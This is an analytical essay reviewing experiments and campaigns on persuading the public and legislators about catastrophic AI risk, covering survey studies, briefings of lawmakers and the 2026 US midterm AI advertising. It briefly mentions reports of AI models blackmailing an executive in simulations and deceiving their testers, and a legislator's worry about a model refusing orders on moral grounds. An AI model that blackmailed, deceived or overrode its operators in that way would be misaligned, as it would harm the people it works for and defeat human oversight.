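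Researchers have since applied the gateway belief model to AI, to promote AI rather than warn about it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked indirectly, by increasing perceived agreement, which then encouraged favourable beliefs and hope. Kahan's objection to correlations may therefore apply here too. The experiments suggest that what people think scientists believe affects their views on AI, but they do not show that a message about scientists' fears would make people more concerned.

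### Nearness, personal stories and bad weather

Many climate campaigners think people ignore climate change because it seems to affect other people, in other places and decades. Psychologists call this psychological distance. Of the approaches tested in the 63-country tournament, reducing this distance strengthened belief the most, but it also reduced tree planting. People in six of those countries did a second task that measured effort, and *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification* reports that reducing distance made them more motivated to exert effort for the climate. The effect on effort may depend on the task, or the long survey may have distorted the tree-planting result.

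Making a danger feel near may not be necessary to motivate people to act. In the tournament run by Sinclair and colleagues, the best exercises about the future increased intentions to act without making climate change feel any closer. Researchers may also have overestimated how distant climate change feels to people.

A personal story can make the danger concrete even when it is much shorter than a film or novel. In 2020, Abel Gustafson and colleagues played politically moderate and conservative Americans a radio clip in which a hunter and angler from North Carolina describes what climate change has done to places he loves. The clip increased belief in climate change and perceived risk, and listeners' worry and compassion seemed to account for much of the effect. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that stories raise perceived environmental risk. The speaker may have mattered as much as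 the story, though, because conservatives might trust a hunter from the South. To separate the two effects, a study would need to have the same man present the facts without his story.

The evidence is mixed on whether disasters make people more concerned about climate change. In 2019, Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on whether people's experience of weather shapes their opinions on climate change and found at most a weak effect. In an American study from 2016, David Konisky and colleagues found that people who had recently been through extreme weather were slightly more concerned, but that events further in the past made no difference.

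Politics affects what people conclude from a disaster. In a 2020 study of California, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that neighbourhoods within five kilometres of a recent wildfire gave 5 to 6 percentage points more support to costly environmental ballot measures. The increase came mainly from Democratic areas, with almost none in Republican ones. In a 2025 study of 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policy, but believing that climate change had affected the weather did. That is only a correlation, and people who already support climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood. Still, it suggests that living through a disaster does little to change people's minds unless they connect it with the larger danger.

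### What carries over to AI

Consensus messaging carries over least well to AI risk, because AI researchers do not agree about existential risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. These numbers are alarming, but a campaigner could not honestly claim 97% agreement, and even 88% agreement added nothing in the climate experiment. Opponents could also lower perceived agreement without misinformation, by quoting real experts who disagree. A message about a narrower point might work better, such as the finding that about 70% of the same researchers thought AI safety research should have higher priority than it did.

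AI also lacks anything like the temperature record, which lets climate campaigners show a rising line that measures at least part of the danger. The nearest equivalent for AI is a chart of test scores, but it measures ability, and readers may see the rise as good news. This makes it harder to use a trend to change beliefs about catastrophe. However, it may be easier to make AI feel close, because anyone who uses a chatbot can notice it improve within months, while nobody can feel the planet warm by about 0.02°C in a year.

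Personal stories like the hunter's depend on something having already happened to the speaker. The case for using them is weaker for AI, since no AI catastrophe has caused visible damage. Asking people to imagine themselves in a bad future doesn't require past harm, so it should transfer better to AI risk.

The findings on extreme weather probably apply even more strongly to AI. If people often fail to learn about climate change from a flood in their own town, they are unlikely to learn much about existential risk from a breach they read about once.

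AI campaigners' clearest advantage over climate campaigners is that American voters are much less divided by party on AI, so a message that fails with Republicans on climate change could still work on AI. On climate change, *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) found that liberals in 60 countries believed in it more than conservatives did (d = 0.35) and supported climate policy more (d = 0.27). The advantage may not last. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* found that politicians in eight countries were more divided than citizens. If AI follows the same course, party leaders could split before most voters do.

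The public's starting beliefs also leave more room for change on AI than on climate change. Most participants in the 63-country tournament already accepted that climate change was real and serious, whereas Americans disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved ratings of AI's potential to cause a catastrophe by up to 7% of the scale, while the best approach in the climate tournament moved belief by 2.3%. The questions were too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with people holding less settled views on AI. Later messages may also reverse such views more easily.

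Safety standards for AI are already so popular that a message can add little support. A pause in AI development divides people more, so a similar message could have a larger effect there.

The most effective message in the tournament on advocacy told people about campaigns that had won. It may be the hardest message to adapt to AI risk. Climate activists can cite decades of laws and cancelled fossil fuel projects. People who campaign against catastrophic AI risk have had less time and fewer victories, so for now they have less evidence that joining them will make a difference.

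## Do arguments for AI catastrophe change the public's mind?

Two experiments with control groups suggest that warnings of an AI catastrophe raise perceived risk a little. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, and the Oxford study *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* tested articles. In both, people rated the danger on a scale of a few steps. Other researchers have asked people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. That estimate is what people who argue about AI catastrophe usually want to change, but these studies have weaker designs.

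### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds by AI Impacts, a small research group best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

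In the main round of 500 people, 65% repeated their first answer, 20% (100 people) raised it and 15% (75 people) lowered it. The average answer rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the people who changed their answers had moved up or down at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The arguments may therefore have raised people's answers slightly or had no effect.

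One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it third most compelling, though it ranked third from last at raising their probability estimates. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from an irrelevant one. That may be too pessimistic, because a reader can be convinced that AI will make music without thinking this has anything to do with extinction.

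The rankings are also unreliable. Each argument had about 45 readers, of whom perhaps nine raised their probability and seven lowered it, so a few people could change an argument's rank by several places. In this sample, the arguments that raised probabilities most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as the invention of catastrophic tools, followed by arguments about AI as a rival species. Similarly, more people in the Quinnipiac poll were worried about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

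But in the first, much smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Chance would produce such a lopsided split only about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, probabilities rose overall. It did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the rounds, but the counterarguments are the most likely explanation. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each counterargument with a reply, in case people were reacting to the mere existence of an objection.

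That is discouraging for campaigners, because they rarely get to speak without someone objecting. In the climate experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, sceptical articles similarly reversed most of the effect of science articles.

### When experts are less worried than the audience

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which is surprising because campaigners use it constantly. The likely reason is that its example of the probability experts put on human extinction was 5%, below the median participant's starting estimate of 11%. Another reader of the post suggested that people first state a higher figure than they believe, then move towards the experts' figure.

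Learning that experts say 5% gives someone who started at 20% a good reason to lower their estimate, and someone who started at 1% a good reason to raise it. More than half the participants started above 5%, so the fall in the average estimate is what we should expect even if everyone trusts experts completely, not a sign of backlash.

The example figure was fair, since the medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A campaigner who quotes those medians may therefore frighten people who had never considered the danger and reassure those who already had. Saying that many researchers take the risk seriously, without giving a number, might avoid the problem, but AI Impacts did not test this.

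### Videos and articles from the news

Real news items seemed to have a larger effect. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports a 2023 study in which Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults. The materials were a video of Elon Musk, a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warning, articles from *Salon* and *Vox*, and two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Before and after, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century and listed the three events they thought most likely to do so.

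The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On the second measure, 40% of participants ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% across the surveys. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did.

Georgiadis had no control group, so we don't know how much of the rise came from participants guessing what she hoped to find. The list of events is especially easy to influence, because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably mention AI when asked what might cause extinction, whether or not the video convinced them. The study also counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect. Applied to the main AI Impacts round, that rule would record an effect for 20% of participants and no effect for the 15% who moved the other way.

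The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's American pool, unless adjusted, is liberal and well educated, and that 74% had voted for Biden over Trump. Georgiadis did not test how long the effect lasted. The summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but the experiments on other topics that followed people for months mostly found that less persisted.

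Noah Wilson reports even larger changes from a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures seem to be people's own reports of how much their views had changed, and Graham and Coppock found that such reports greatly overstate change. This makes the figures hard to compare with measured increases.

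### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience that listened for about an hour, while most people read an argument about AI for a few minutes at best. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

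About 180 people came to the event, and 89 of them could be matched across surveys before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

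| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96% because it was already so high, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People's confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers.

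Newcomers plausibly moved most because they heard the most that was new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce part of the pattern by itself. The fall among experts comes from two people.

This audience was unusual because people who attend an evening talk on why AI will kill everyone are already interested in the subject. Their average estimate before the talk was about twice that of AI Impacts' participants. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the paper's two authors, and anyone who left early because they were unimpressed would be missing from the second survey. The result shows that an hour with a committed advocate can move some interested people by one step on a scale, but it is weak evidence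 about people who would not have attended.

Still, whether counterarguments make people less worried about AI may depend on whether someone answers them. AI Impacts' participants became less worried after reading objections that nobody answered, while the Harvard audience, which had Soares there to answer objections, became more worried. This is only a guess because the two groups differed in so many other ways, but researchers could easily test it by adding replies to the objections in half the copies of a text.

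People who know AI well seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) randomly assigned 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to one of four readings. Three were warnings, including a sober account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant and was similar across the readings.

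Only 87 people finished the reading and reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, far larger than a short text usually achieves. One participant complained that the reading extended a trend line on a graph as if nothing could interrupt it, which suggests the kind of objection an argument for experts has to overcome. Longer exposure may not help much, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of debate barely moved specialists or skilled forecasters.

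### Frightening content and humanlike wording

Critics say that describing AI as "thinking" and "deciding" feeds exaggerated beliefs about it, including fears of a takeover. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 Americans without a background in computing. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without humanlike wording. For example, the humanlike version said nobody understands how the models "think", while the other version referred to the mechanisms behind them.

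The wording made no clear difference. The combined data favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of human control, and were inconclusive for the other. Talk of AI "wanting" things probably misleads the public less than some people worry, and alarms them less than others hope, at least after a single reading.

Another 97 people read Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report on simulations in which AI models blackmailed an executive. These readers came to view AI's effect on society less positively and to have less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data but don't measure how far people's views moved.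 The changes in views of AI's social impact were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had an effect than if it had none. For views of safety testing, the ratio was 37.

On loss of human control, the outcome closest to existential risk, the result was inconclusive. Views on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed.

The finding on social impact is more solid than the one on safety testing. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If people tend to answer the later questions more pessimistically, the packet would seem to have an effect even if it had none. Comparing the "Doomsday" readers with the people who read neutral explanations would remove this problem, but the reported test measures only the change within the "Doomsday" group.

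Hou and colleagues chose frightening material partly because of an earlier experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, which, unlike theirs, had a control group. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, while the others also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also made federal regulation seem slightly more important (by 0.21 points), but the article on benefits did not make it seem less important.

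These are large effects for one article, and bad news had about twice the effect of good news. The effects may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article and could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The experiment is good evidence that the press can make people more negative about AI. But because the risks described were mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and pupils no longer learning to write, it tells us little about belief in catastrophe.

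### Who delivers the warning

One commenter on the Georgiadis study thought the CNN segment worked especially well because people regard Hawking as a genius and don't associate him with a political side. Another thought it worked because James Barrat, who speaks in the same video, is a good talker. Testing these explanations would require keeping the content the same while changing the messenger, which a comparison of different videos doesn't do.

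Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Their texts described either how AI could save energy or how much energy it uses, and attributed the information to a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about energy use lowered beliefs about AI's environmental effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a news outlet. The text about saving energy raised them by 20 and 21 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the study's outcomes, a preference about refrigerators.

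The negative text discussed only energy and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 11 points. People seem to form a general impression of AI and adjust it when they hear bad news of any kind. This helps campaigners who want a cautious public, but it also means people can give a gloomier answer about humanity's future without having changed their minds about the risk of losing control of AI.

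The messenger may still matter. Both versions in this experiment relied on scientists' findings, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. Warnings about AI catastrophe, however, often come from the heads of AI companies, whom most of the public distrusts.

*Data for "Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?"* (Zhang, April 2026) describes an experiment that covers more of the relevant messengers. In it, 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at an invented social media post about a visible or invisible AI risk. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Zhang measured trust in AI, fear and how credible the post seemed. The data are public, but no results seem to have been published yet. The results won't show whether a company's warning makes catastrophe seem more probable,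 because Zhang didn't ask participants how probable they thought it was.

### What a stated probability means

Much of this evidence depends on ordinary people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and those estimates change a great deal with how the question is asked.

AI Impacts had people answer by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. People who got buttons gave substantially lower probabilities at the start, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made small numbers seem acceptable. People who got sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of them may not have changed their minds. Kestin and Soares also used ranges, but four of their seven began at 40% or higher, which may have pushed answers up. Their ranges can also exaggerate small changes, since someone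 who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far more extreme case. College graduates who answered in percentages gave AI a median 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The examples may have pulled answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. Either way, most of these people can't have had a settled figure in mind.

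The public's priorities give a similar impression. According to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory found that only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI when asked an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the electorate expects everyone to die but thinks mainly about prices, though some of the 27% may believe it and think nothing can be done.

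The format of a question can distort people's answers, so we learn almost nothing about whether people believe 24% from a poll that puts the public's average probability at 24%. Changes measured against a control group are more trustworthy than levels, because any distortion from the format affects both groups. But the size of the change still depends on the format, so if one study finds a rise of 1.3 points and another finds 6.8, we can't conclude that the second message was five times better. Researchers could learn more by asking for a probability in two formats and adding a comparison, such as whether AI or a pandemic is more likely to kill a billion people. If a message moved all three answers in the same direction, it would have changed more than how people answer one type of question.

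## What persuades policymakers?

A legislator considering an AI safety law has to decide whether to support a particular bill, with its costs and exemptions, and then defend her vote to her constituents. She can vote for it without settling on a probability of catastrophe. A message that raises concern in a survey may not help her with either task. A page on how another state enforces a similar law might, even though most survey respondents would find it dull.

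### Staff, colleagues and voters

Most messages to a legislator go to her staff first, and some may never be read. Noveck (2025) told a congressional committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, about 415 a day for each of its 535 members. Committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. British legislators have even less help. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. A campaigner therefore often has to persuade an overworked assistant that a subject deserves the legislator's time.

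Legislators also learn from one another. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", where Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and exchange information about industry lobbying.

According to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University, state legislators choose which issues to take up partly in response to local constituents and national politicians, and most strongly in response to politically engaged partisans in their own states. If that holds for AI, a campaign might achieve more by getting a few thousand party activists to raise the subject than by making a million people slightly more worried.

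### An email to every state legislator

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories or expert information do more to interest legislators in AI policy. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Each office got one of six randomly assigned emails. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and the other about ethics.

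One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, the figures would be 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. With about 2,400 offices for each type of email, the margin of error on that 0.6-point gap would be about 2 points. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that either stories or expert information attracts more interest than the other.

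*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a shorter account for the London School of Economics, describes the stories as at least as persuasive as the expert information. But opening a message or clicking on a link doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. An assistant may click on a link and never mention it to the legislator, and a legislator may attend a webinar because she disagrees with the organisers. The control email also gave people less to click on, so part of the increase may be only because offices prefer an article or a fact sheet to an organisation's home page.

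The emails about ethics drew as much interest as those about competition, in both parties. Legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed laws on AI. The finding about staff and sessions is awkward for campaigners, because the legislatures with the least access to expertise were also the hardest to reach.

The experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. Neither theme was catastrophe, so the study doesn't show whether an email about extinction would have done as well as one about a wrongful arrest. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a similar study of federal and state policymakers, which used emails about substance use and also measured attention.

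### When officials read research

Other experiments have studied officials' beliefs and actions, not just their attention. The strongest evidence that information can change policy comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with local governments in Brazil.

In the larger experiment, researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained that trials in several countries had found that such letters work, and the mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Since only about 38%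 of the invited mayors attended, this implies that the invitation raised it by about 4 points on average.

Few persuasion experiments measure an outcome as consequential as a government's policy more than a year later. However, a reminder letter is about as easy a policy as a mayor could adopt, because it costs little, few people object to it, and she can stop sending it if it fails. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have had a similar effect.

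In their other experiment, which measured beliefs, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores. The officials had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a study had found. On average, they gave up the equivalent of about $36. Those who saw the result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that officials resisted results they disliked, though the experiment could not measure this precisely.

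*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) looked more closely at the size of such changes. Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of these, 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. This sample is still relevant because ministers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these.

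Participants used sliders to show how likely they thought various effects of a school programme were. They then saw invented results that were either two points better or two points worse than they expected, with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none. A person who weighs evidence correctly revises her estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = v / (v + s).

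Here v is the variance of her own estimate (how unsure she is) and s is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose she expects the programme to raise enrolment by 2 points and a study finds 4. If the two variances are equal, k is 1/2 and she should revise her estimate to 3. If the study's variance is four times hers, k is 1/5 and she should revise it only to 2.4.

Participants treated precise and imprecise studies too much alike. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Together, these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone with the same starting beliefs who reasoned correctly would, and to be too confident in that estimate. Policymakers, practitioners and researchers did not differ significantly in these errors, but policymakers were more optimistic and more certain to begin with, despite knowing less about the programmes.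 Participants took more account of precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its margin of error.

In that experiment, "good news" meant that a programme worked well. Vivalt and Coville did not test whether officials also discount bad news about dangers. If officials do, a warning about AI would meet more resistance than a report that a safety measure works.

### Strong evidence and unwelcome evidence

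*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published by Good Authority, describes an experiment that comes close to comparing how statistics and anecdotes affect officials. Daniel Bergan and colleagues showed 232 elected local officials in the United States either strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdotal report, such as a news story about one programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

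Stories may therefore be enough to get an official's attention but not her support. This reading is tentative, because a dull local news item is a poor test of storytelling, and officials who answer researchers' surveys may care about research more than most officials do.

Campaigners on existential risk from AI can offer evidence from large samples for only parts of their argument, such as how often current models break rules in tests, or whether inspections have prevented accidents in other industries.

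Politicians' prior attitudes also affect how they interpret evidence. In survey experiments published in 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on how well public services performed. The politicians were less accurate when the figures conflicted with their prior attitudes, for instance on public and private provision. Prior attitudes mattered more when politicians received more evidence, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome the bias.

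Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, found more encouraging results in a national survey of American local and state policymakers. Lee presented established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some would be more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. He compared officials who saw the findings with those who did not, and the same officials' answers before and after seeing them. Both their beliefs and their policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis with Lee's code and got nearly identical results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

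The Danish and American results can both be right, because Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether politicians read figures correctly, while Lee tested whether officials changed their positions. The officials in Lee's study also received experts' conclusion rather than raw figures, which left less room for misreading. A campaigner could reasonably infer that a short expert conclusion is safer than a long appendix of data.

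Politicians may still be easier to persuade about AI than about rent control, because they have had less time to take sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, with some deference to nonpartisan experts. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes testing whether briefings make legislators more likely to back real bills, the decision campaigners care about most. He worked for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in a southern state and met about 75 legislators. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each legislator four, chosen at random. Legislators became more likely to co-sponsor the bills he had briefed them on, and so did colleagues who shared their offices.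 These were ordinary bills and the briefings came from a caucus inside the legislature, whereas an outside group warning about extinction would start with less trust and ask legislators for more.

### What happens in meetings about extinction

García Martínez has published an account of briefing parliamentarians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so she is an interested party. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, about a third from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords and slightly fewer from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimates that 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. One in three later publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which meant acknowledging concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most powerful systems.

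A politician takes a bigger risk by signing such a statement than a survey respondent does by ticking a box. The signatures show that at least two dozen legislators did not think the subject too strange to address publicly. We can't tell how many of them changed their minds, because García Martínez had no comparison group and did not measure beliefs beforehand. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be inclined to agree.

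García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because listeners then ask why they should believe a stranger. She instead shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. This seems to conflict with Engagious' focus groups, in which conservatives were unmoved by executives' warnings. Some parliamentarians shared the suspicion that executives were hyping their products, but in a meeting she could respond to it, which a dial-test script doesn't allow. She told them that independent scientists and former employees had given similar warnings.

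She also brings polls and press cuttings to show that constituents care, along with reports of AI models deceiving their testers. She uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built" to explain why developers do not fully understand their systems. She argues that legislators need lines like that because anyone who supports the campaign will have to explain why in their own words. This is a practical argument for giving reasons as well as arousing emotion, but she uses all these techniques in a single meeting, so we cannot tell from her success rate which of them worked.

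The objections she heard were often about institutions. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system. A staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes. A campaigner who replied with experts' estimates of the risk of extinction would not have addressed either objection, because neither is mainly about probability.

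ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members and staff of the US Congress since mid-2025 on extinction risk and a proposed global ban on superintelligence. That figure measures access rather than persuasion, since an office may grant a meeting out of courtesy.

Legislators' own statements cover a wider range of worries. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, another Republican, feared that a model might block lethal military action on "moral" grounds. McGuire's worry is a version of losing control of AI, though many safety campaigners would worry more about a model that never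 refused. These remarks are also evidence from interested parties, since politicians choose their public worries with voters in mind, and they do not show what first persuaded the legislators.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigners can also try to reach legislators through elections. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that experts largely set the agenda in the early years of US AI policy and that the public had little part in shaping solutions. By the November 2026 congressional elections, candidates in many races were running ads about AI.

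Groups that favoured lighter regulation often avoided mentioning AI. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political action committees, said it backed candidates who would support a single national framework for AI, create jobs and protect families (Leading the Future, 2025). But *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the network's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly. The closest it came was a reference to technology investment and the race with China. The network's other early advertisement attacked Alex Bores, a New York Democrat known for supporting AI safety rules.

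Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called Gober a "MAGA warrior". The super PACs evidently expected appeals to party loyalty to win more votes than arguments about AI. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October they were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

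On the other side, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates that the campaigns spent $60 million on them. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington, but some candidates warned of AI's dangers or promised to protect children. Tech Oversight campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it has an interest in the message's success.

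Democrats won both houses by wide margins. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, called the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

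The election results cannot show what the advertising achieved. Many Republicans without any AI money also lost, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence that voters objected to his backers. If the national swing moved a district by six points and an advertisement moved it by one, a count of wins and losses would barely reflect the advertisement's effect. The groups also chose which candidates to support, so those candidates may have had different chances of winning from the start. And when an advertisement attacks data centres, electricity bills and billionaires at once, the results cannot show which message had an effect.

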